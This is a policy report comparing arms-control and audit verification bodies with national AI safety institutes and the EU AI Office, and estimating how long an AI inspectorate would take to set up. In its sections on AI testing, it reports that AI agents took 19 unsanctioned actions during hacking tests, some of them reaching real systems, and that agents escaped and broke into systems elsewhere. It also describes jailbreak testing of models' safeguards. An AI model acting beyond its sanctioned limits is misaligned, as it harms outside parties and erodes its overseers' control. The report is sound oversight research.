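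At the Utah site, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet team started with a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a declared missile stage or large cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the dimensions of a Pershing II's first stage.

Measurements alone were not enough at Votkinsk because the plant still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and an SS-20 might have left in an SS-25's container. The Americans planned to X-ray the railcars with a scanner called CargoScan, and they did not consider their monitoring fully operational without it. By June 1989 the inspectors had houses, an office and television cameras, but no working scanner. Soviet engineers still had to finish its buildings, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures (Federation of American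 Scientists).

In March 1990 three railcars carrying missiles left the plant without a scan, though the Soviets opened one missile's container for the Americans to look inside. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant settling the procedures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the scanner was running by the end of the month, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived.

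Having only two parties helped here, because each government knew that if it obstructed inspectors at its own factory, the other could do the same. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often complained about how the Americans were treating the Soviet team in Utah, so the American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves.

The treaty's inspectors visited the sites on the lists, so they could miss missiles kept elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty without telling American negotiators.

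### Iraq after the Gulf War

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), led by Rolf Ekeus, started even faster because Iraq had just lost a war. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted within days. According to the United Nations, an exchange of letters in May gave inspectors the right to enter any site without notice, copy any record and send samples abroad for analysis. The United States later refused to let OPCW inspectors send samples out of its territory.

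UNSCOM mostly borrowed its inspectors. Governments lent specialists for each mission, along with aircraft and equipment worth about twice the commission's cash spending of $25 million to $30 million a year, which put the full cost at about $75 million to $90 million a year. Much of the early cash came from frozen Iraqi assets, so UNSCOM depended less than the OPCW did on members paying their dues. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its teams, including Scott Ritter, a marine officer from the first American team at Votkinsk.

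Inspectors borrowed from a government may still be working for it. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, which supported Iraq's long-standing complaint that inspectors were spies.

The inspectors' sweeping powers could not make Iraq tell the truth either. Iraq declared 53 long-range missiles in April 1991, then admitted to 89 more in March 1992. It also said in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. That August it conceded only "defensive" research, and it kept to this story until July 1995, when UNSCOM's investigators had gathered evidence it could not explain away. Iraq admitted putting biological agents into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. It then handed over documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

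The United Nations chronology also records warning shots, a four-day stand-off in a car park over nuclear documents, and delays of up to 17 hours at site gates in 1996. UNSCOM still destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and the main biological weapons plant. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, American searchers found no remaining stockpiles. The inspections had therefore achieved more than Washington believed, although UNSCOM had never been able to show that nothing was left.

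### Syria in 2013

Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, four days after the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council approved the mission. The group was made up of 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff, according to OPCW's *News release from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2013). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they were there to enforce, did not become binding on Syria until 14 October.

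The agency sent inspectors in four days, but it had 16 years' experience and already employed them, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly governments could create a new agency. Syria's government also had strong reasons to let the inspectors in, because the United States had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and Russia, Syria's ally, had helped arrange the deal.

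After ten days, the OPCW-UN advance team in Syria had inspected three sites and grown to about 60 people (OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW-UN press release [update] on the advance team in Syria* (2013)). By 1 November, 34 days after the Security Council's resolution, Syria was on course to have disabled its declared production equipment, except possibly at two sites that were too dangerous to reach (The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*). Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, during the civil war.

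The elimination of Syria's chemical weapons covered only what Syria had declared. OPCW staff began finding gaps in the declaration in 2014, and they had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding issues by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

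The inspectors noticed the problem early but could not solve it while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. His government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria's representative at the UN said the new government had by then helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

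Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that his country will ever produce a fully accurate declaration of its chemical weapons. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports his view that Israeli air strikes and fighting in the region have complicated the search.

### The American audit regulator

The closest precedent for overseeing private AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in July 2002 after the Enron scandal. Its first chairman and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission both lost their jobs because of a dispute over the chairman. The board started work on 6 January 2003 with eight people and no connected telephones, in offices that had belonged to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen (PCAOB 2004).

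The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board began inspecting the four largest audit firms in June 2003. The firms agreed to this, although they did not have to register with the board until October. George Diacont, who ran the programme, said of the task, "They are asking me to build a plane while I am flying it." According to the SEC Historical Society, he hired former partners of the big firms to design the inspections. By September he had 20 inspectors ready to examine four audits at each firm.

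The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could begin checking auditors before writing its own standards because, in April 2003, it adopted the profession's existing ones as interim rules. It planned to review them one by one later. The Treasury lent the board $20 million, and in August the board sent its first bills to about 8,500 companies and investment funds, charging the largest the most. It repaid the loan within the year.

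The PCAOB's quick start in 2003 was a reduced version of its plan. Accountancy Age's *Delays hit US inspection of Big Four* (2003) reported that the board blamed delays on the search for a chairman and the difficulty of finding 100 inspectors. The inspectors reviewed sixteen audits, a tiny sample of the thousands that the Big Four performed, but they found significant errors that the firms had missed. The board published its reports in August 2004 (PCAOB, *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms*, 2004).

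The board found it harder to keep up with inspections than to start them. Early in 2004 it hoped to inspect about 150 firms that year besides the Big Four, but the programme it then designed covered only 100 in total. Compliance Week later reported that the board was well behind its required schedule. The law also kept criticism of a firm's internal quality controls secret unless the firm failed to fix the problem within a year, and the board did not publish any such criticism of a Big Four firm until 2011.

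Hiring from the auditing profession made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) competent quickly, but it also created a risk of leaks to the firms it inspected. In January 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners over a scheme to give KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. An AI inspectorate that recruited from AI companies would face the same risk.

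### A test-ban network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and after Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of them, including the United States and China, had not done so. The signatories nevertheless created a preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, and funded it to start building the treaty's monitoring system.

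About nine-tenths of the 337 facilities planned for the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system are working. Its stations record tremors in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

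Scientists had been preparing for the CTBTO's monitoring network for almost forty years. In 1958 Eastern and Western experts meeting in Geneva outlined a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. The United States then paid for seismic research and, in the 1960s, for more than a hundred stations around the world with identical instruments. From 1976 an international group of seismologists worked out how countries could share their data, though for most of that time no test ban was in prospect. The last of the group's three large trials, which began in 1995, gave the CTBTO a working model to copy.

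Governments also had to agree on what a seismic signal meant. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimated the size of a test from the magnitude of its tremor, with a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. Seismic waves lose less energy under the Soviet test site than under Nevada, which makes *a* about 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 440 kilotons.

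In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. Instruments measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, which gave the yield without relying on distant seismographs. In 1990 the two governments agreed on verification rules for the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and both soon ratified it.

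When North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, the CTBTO's monitoring network was only a little over half complete, but more than twenty stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later a station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. The network found no radioactive trace of North Korea's 2009 test, though, and such a trace is the surest remote sign that an explosion was nuclear.

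The CTBTO has the methods, staff and money of a verification body, but lacks most of the legal authority. An on-site inspection could settle doubtful cases, but the CTBTO has no right to make one until the treaty enters into force. Until then it can only practise, as it did in Jordan in 2014. Countries can also stop sending data. Several Russian stations stopped doing so in August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a missile test range.

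### Which advantages an AI inspectorate would have

An AI inspectorate would have some of these advantages, depending on what its inspectors had to check.

Lajoie could ask the armed services for Russian speakers who knew missiles, and Diacont could recruit experienced auditors from existing firms. An inspectorate that only counted chips could similarly borrow export-control officers and datacentre engineers. One that evaluated models or monitored research would have far fewer people to draw on, because most of the specialists work for AI companies.

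AI inspectors could count chips on the first day, as the Americans counted missiles, but they have no agreed way of establishing what the chips computed. A regulator of AI auditors also could not adopt existing standards, as the PCAOB did, because nobody has written any that the profession accepts. Any standards would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. They add that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding them would be much weaker evidence of a violation than finding a banned missile.

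Votkinsk suggests that inspectors can start with a crude method while engineers finish a better one. For AI, inspectors could begin by counting chips and watching what enters and leaves a datacentre. But the agreement would have to authorise the later equipment in some detail, since the dispute over CargoScan arose even though the treaty already allowed it.

Like the INF Treaty, a deal between the United States and China would have the advantage of few parties, and Whole-Lab Inspection depends on that advantage. But INF inspectors watched two countries give up a class of weapon, while AI inspectors would watch companies use technology that both governments want to keep. The hosts would therefore have more to hide and more reason to suspect spying.

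Congress could compel American AI companies to admit inspectors, much as it forced audit firms to register or lose their public-company clients. 598 firms had registered by the October 2003 deadline. No one could impose inspections on the United States or China as the Security Council did on Iraq.

Secure funding would be the easiest advantage to copy, because AI companies are few and rich. The PCAOB's estimated budget for its first year was $36.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List* (2003). That is more than twice CAISI's current $15 million, even before adjusting for inflation. A fee on developers could raise as much, but the FRONTIER Act's fee would pay only for a register.

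AI verification researchers have had only a few years to do the technical groundwork, while the seismologists had four decades. They have no equivalent of the 1988 experiment, since no government has publicly let a rival measure what one of its datacentres was computing.

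## National AI safety institutes: quick to open, slow to gain power

In November 2023, Britain and the United States opened institutes to test what AI models can do, and both were testing unreleased models within about a year. The institutes test only what companies choose to show them. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but it gained that power only on 2 August 2026.

### The British institute

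In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on general-purpose AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and began hiring researchers from AI companies and universities. On 2 November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched its permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for some national security risks because the tests rely on secret knowledge.

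By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models, so it took less than ten months to set up. Because it is a directorate of the science ministry, ministers could create it without an Act of Parliament, by spending money and appointing people. Creating it this way also left it with no legal powers.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release (MLex's *UK AI model testing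 leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

One argument for the voluntary system is that companies may show the institute more because it cannot punish them. Engineers might say much less to a tester that could block a release. Giving that power to a separate regulator would reduce this problem but not remove it, since companies would know that the regulator would receive the findings.

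The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader, although ministers said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

Britain's institute is now by far the largest of its kind. In mid-2026 it had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. With the American budget at $15 million, that implies almost $90 million a year. In October the government promised an additional £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

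The AI Security Institute still depends heavily on a few people. Jade Leung, who helped set it up and was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September and became its part-time vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Parliament has also had trouble overseeing the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

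### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long experience with measurement but very little with regulation. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. The Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the year.

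In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That was ten months after Harris's announcement. The institute ran its first joint test with the British that autumn.

President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the institute in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said, as quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. CAISI's new duties included guarding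 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to a copy of the statement at Texas Border Business. That duty is hard to reconcile with producing results that foreign governments are supposed to trust.

The center kept testing models, however. By May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The change of name did less damage than many people had feared, and less than the trouble that came in 2026.

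### How a test works

An institute first needs access to the model. Companies that have signed agreements provide it, ideally some weeks before release. NIST reports that developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question about nerve agents, and someone may later find a way past the refusals. They can test the safeguards separately on the finished version.

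The institutes then test the model in several ways. They ask it questions that normally take a trained biologist or chemist to answer. They give it a computer and have it try to break into others. They also write prompts meant to get past its safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking.

The early results show how rough such measurements can be. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic. The Americans set it 40 hacking challenges, of which it solved 13, while the best comparison model solved 14. A month later they reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 18. If the 40 challenges are treated as a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of a 35% score is

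√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The gap between 13 and 14 was therefore meaningless, and even o1's lead of ten points could easily have been luck. Bigger sets of challenges would fix this, but they take time to write, and companies usually want to release a model quickly.

Evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do. In June 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that the British institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place before launch. It is unclear from the exchange whether Anthropic had fixed the worst flaws by then, but if it had not, the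 institute could have done nothing about it.

Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. The British institute publishes research under its own name, and developers describe some of its findings in the documents they issue with new models. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, the American one. That may understate CAISI's work, since its agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

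Testing has itself become risky. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the British institute ran 122 tests of hacking ability in which agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of which reached real systems (eWeek). The institute found no resulting harm and, to its credit, published the episode. Because AI agents can act outside a test, unlike the samples a chemical inspector handles, an AI inspectorate will need a kind of containment that older agencies never had to build.

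### Late access in 2024

Leading companies agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their next models. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

The difficulty was partly practical, because a company may still be changing a model days before its launch and does not want a copy of its most valuable product on someone else's computers. Over the following months the companies and institutes settled on remote access, and the two joint tests at the end of 2024 took place before release. The evaluators still had little time, and they warned that their results were preliminary.

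The fix was therefore a contract. It has lasted reasonably well, but a company can still withhold a model it considers too secret or too urgent to share. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary sharing. It asks developers to give the federal government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

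### What the tests have found

In May 2024 the British institute published its first results, from tests of five models it did not name. All five were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. Several answered chemistry and biology questions at about the level of an expert, but none could do much on hacking problems harder than those set for school pupils.

The AI Security Institute has since published research that a company would have had little reason to pay for. In one study, published in *Science*, almost 77,000 people discussed politics with AI models, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Another study compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models. The institute found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap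 of six to ten months through most of 2025. This matters for every proposal to check only the largest developers, because once the best closed model acquires a dangerous hacking skill, a verifier may have about half a year before people can download a similar model.

CAISI's best-known reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The US government has an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could download the same model and check it. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking (Khanna (2026)). Neither institute needed Moonshot's permission, because Moonshot had published the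 weights.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to explain the departures.

Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the center had another new name, the Center for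 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to measure models' hacking abilities in a classified process. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out a month after the pause began, so there was at least one exception.

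There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help someone do it, and the NSA knows far more about hacking than a small civilian office. But when results are secret, customers get no warning from them, other researchers cannot use them to find mistakes in the method, and a government is free to ignore findings it dislikes.

The government has shown that it can act on dangerous models, but CAISI has had little influence. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit a new model to government-approved users (Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*). CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations did little to shape the decision. Presidential advisers and business leaders debated the restrictions instead.

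The center is also short of money. Its $15 million for the year came from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts only the $10 million and puts it at about an eighth of the British budget. At the end of September none of the center's six teams was hiring, and it hires only American citizens (NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*), which rules out many of the people who could do the work.

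A House committee voted unanimously in June to put the center into law and authorise up to $20 million a year for it until 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). An early draft of the Great American AI Act, the package behind the FRONTIER Act, would also have had CAISI license IVOs.

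### Other countries and the network

Several governments copied the British and American institutes within two years. Most put theirs inside an organisation that already existed, which saved time.

| Country | Start | Form | Initial scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Office inside a government IT agency | Staff drawn largely from existing agencies |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Existing university research centre with a new title | S$50 million, already granted to the centre |
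| Canada | November 2024 | New institute working with existing research bodies | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Unit of a state research laboratory | About 30 staff planned |
| France | January 2025 | Partnership of existing agencies | No new legal body |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Office inside a ministry | A$29.9 million |

None of these institutes can compel a company to hand over a model. They mainly write guidance, develop tests and advise their governments. This work is useful, particularly in languages other than English, where safeguards tend to be weaker.

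The governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and an international network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members included the EU and Kenya but not China, which set up its own association of research bodies in 2025. The network has run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. In the first exercise, small differences in how each team set up a test changed the scores, which would matter if such scores were used to enforce a treaty. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

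The network has no inspectors and no treaty to enforce. It might one day agree on the test methods that a treaty would need, as the seismologists did for detecting nuclear explosions. But the seismologists' group included Soviet scientists, whereas the network has no Chinese members.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024, soon after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and planned for about 140 staff. Only some of them work on the most capable models, because the office also handles research funding, industrial policy and guidance on the Act.

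The EU AI Office has stronger powers than any national institute. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through its normal interface or with deeper access, including to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

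The EU AI Office has limited technical capacity. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside firms to build tests for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The British institute spends several times that every year. The office also started late. Companies and testers had already worked together for two years and formed habits before it could demand anything.

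The first real use of these powers may be close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed escapes and break-ins by AI agents. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission was already asking the companies how they contain and test their models.

The case could depend on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that the escapes happened during such testing. If they are right, the Act gives the office little power over models during the period when they are least understood. The Commission could reply that a hacked third party is not part of anyone's research, or that the models were also on sale. An early ruling either way would help other governments more than another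 set of test scores.

### Dates and missing parts

| Stage | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | April 2023 | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None | August 2026 |
| First test | By February 2024 | Autumn 2024 | None publicly known |
| First serious failure known | April 2024: late access | June 2026: halt to public reports | – |
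| Repair | Late 2024, by agreement | Not yet | – |

The British and American institutes took about ten and twelve months to set up, among the shortest times for any body that started without experienced inspectors to borrow. This was partly because both governments skipped getting anyone to accept an obligation, the stage that took the IAEA's founders and the chemical weapons negotiators longest. The EU did not skip that stage, and has waited almost three years so far.

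| Part | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No | No | Yes |
| Access | By agreement | By agreement | By law, barely used |
| Staff | Strong | Skilled but few, with no permanent head | Few model testers |
| Methods | Good on capabilities, weaker on deception | Similar, partly classified | Largely still to be bought |
| Consequences | None | None of its own | Fines, restriction, withdrawal |

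The smaller institutes have little beyond some staff and shared methods. Britain has the best testers, but the legal powers belong to the EU, and the British cannot pass on what companies have told them in confidence. The AI Act does let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. That is the quickest way for the AI Office to get skilled testers, if it can find some who are not already under contract to the companies it wants to investigate.

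## How long setting up would take for AI

Licensed verifiers and international inspectors would need new laws and obligations, which the British and American AI safety institutes were set up without. The records of ten existing bodies give a rough idea of how much time these requirements add.

### Ten bodies and their five dates

The numbers in brackets are months since the previous date in the row. The last column gives the set-up lag. A dash means there is no clear date.

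| Body | Political decision | Legal authority | First real check | First serious failure known | Repair | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Dec 1953 | Jul 1957 (44) | 1962 (about 60) | 1991 (about 350) | May 1997 (about 70) | About 100 |
| OPCW | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 (52) | Jun 1997 (1) | Jan 2001 (43) | 2003 (about 30) | 53 |
| US missile inspectors | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 (6) | Jul 1988 (1) | 1990 (about 24) | – | 7 |
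| UN commission in Iraq | Apr 1991 | Apr 1991 (0) | Jun 1991 (2) | Mar 1992 (9) | – | 2 |
| PCAOB, the US audit regulator | Jul 2002 | Jul 2002 (0) | Jun 2003 (10) | Jan 2018 (175) | – | 10 |
| OPCW mission in Syria | Sep 2013 | Sep 2013 (0) | Oct 2013 (under 1) | 2014 (about 9) | From Dec 2024 (about 125) | Under 1 |
| Test-ban organisation | Sep 1996 | None | None | Aug 2019 | – | 362 so far |
| UK AI institute | Apr 2023 | None | Feb 2024 (10) | Apr 2024 (2) | Late 2024 (about 7) | 10 |
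| US AI institute | Nov 2023 | None | Autumn 2024 (about 12) | Jun 2026 (about 20) | Not yet | About 12 |
| EU AI Office | Dec 2023 | Aug 2026 (32) | None known | – | – | 36 so far |

Some of the failure dates are judgement calls. The PCAOB fell behind its inspection schedule long before 2018, but the table uses the leak of its inspection lists to KPMG because that did more to undermine the inspections. The table dates the missile inspectors' failure from East Germany's disclosure of banned missiles, and the test-ban organisation's failure from when Russian stations stopped sending data.

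The median lag is about 11 months, but nearly all the bodies that needed a new treaty or law took much longer. The lag was a year or less when one government acted alone, or when the Security Council imposed inspections on a country that had lost a war or faced air strikes. When many governments had to accept an obligation, the lag was 53 months in one case and about 100 months in another, and in a third it has lasted 30 years and has not ended. The EU AI Office belongs in this slower group because its powers needed the agreement of the member states and the European Parliament. The missile treaty was faster than the other new treaties and laws, but it had only two parties.

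The date of a body's first inspection is also a poor guide to when it will work well. Of the eight bodies that have made a first inspection, six had a serious public failure within four years. The OPCW did not fix its cash shortage until about ten years after the convention opened for signature. A proposal that assumes a reliable verifier should allow time for failures to happen and be fixed.

### What has to wait for what

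If a verification body starts hiring staff, developing methods and gaining access only after it has legal authority, and those three steps then run side by side, the slowest of them decides when inspections begin:

lag = time to authority + the longest of (hiring, methods, access)

Suppose passing a law takes 18 months and developing inspection methods takes 24. If work on the methods starts only after the law passes, the first inspection comes 42 months after the political decision. If it starts on the day of the decision, the first inspection comes after 24 months.

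That assumes the body can hire its staff and get into the sites within the six months after the law passes. If hiring takes a year and cannot start until the law takes effect in month 18, the first inspection comes in month 30, even if the methods are finished sooner. No compulsory inspection can happen before month 18, however early everyone starts.

The OPCW came closest to doing everything at once, since its Preparatory Commission hired and trained people while governments ratified the treaty. The PCAOB had its authority from the first day and spent the next ten months finding a chairman, staff and money. The IAEA did almost everything in sequence.

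For AI, developing the verification methods may take longest. Harack and colleagues allow five years for rules on datacentre computation. That would mean a lag of at least 60 months if the work began at the political decision, and at least 78 months if it waited 18 months for a treaty to enter into force.

### The same lags in doublings

A long delay in setting up a verification body does more harm when the technology changes quickly. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The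 time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimated that models' time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Dividing a setup delay in months by 3.6 gives the number of doublings that would fit into it.

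| Lag | Example | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | US missile inspectors | 1.9 | 4 times | About 100 hours |
| 10 months | UK AI institute, PCAOB | 2.8 | 7 times | About 185 hours |
| 24 months | Methods started at the decision | 6.7 | 100 times | 1.4 working years |
| 42 months | Methods started after the law | 11.7 | 3,250 times | 44 working years |
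| 53 months | OPCW, signature to first inspection | 14.7 | 27,000 times | 365 working years |

Rules written for one generation of models would be applied to a later one. A legislature might write tests for models that can do a few days' work, but by the first inspection, models would be able to do jobs lasting more than a year.

AI models have already become too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 it had enlarged its set of tasks but was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had to add harder tasks for the November update. The original task set and its first enlargement together lasted about 14 months, less time than the FRONTIER Act would take to produce its first IVO report.

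The table is not a forecast, and its last row shows this best. It gives a horizon of 365 years, which nobody could ever measure because nobody can time a person on a task that long.

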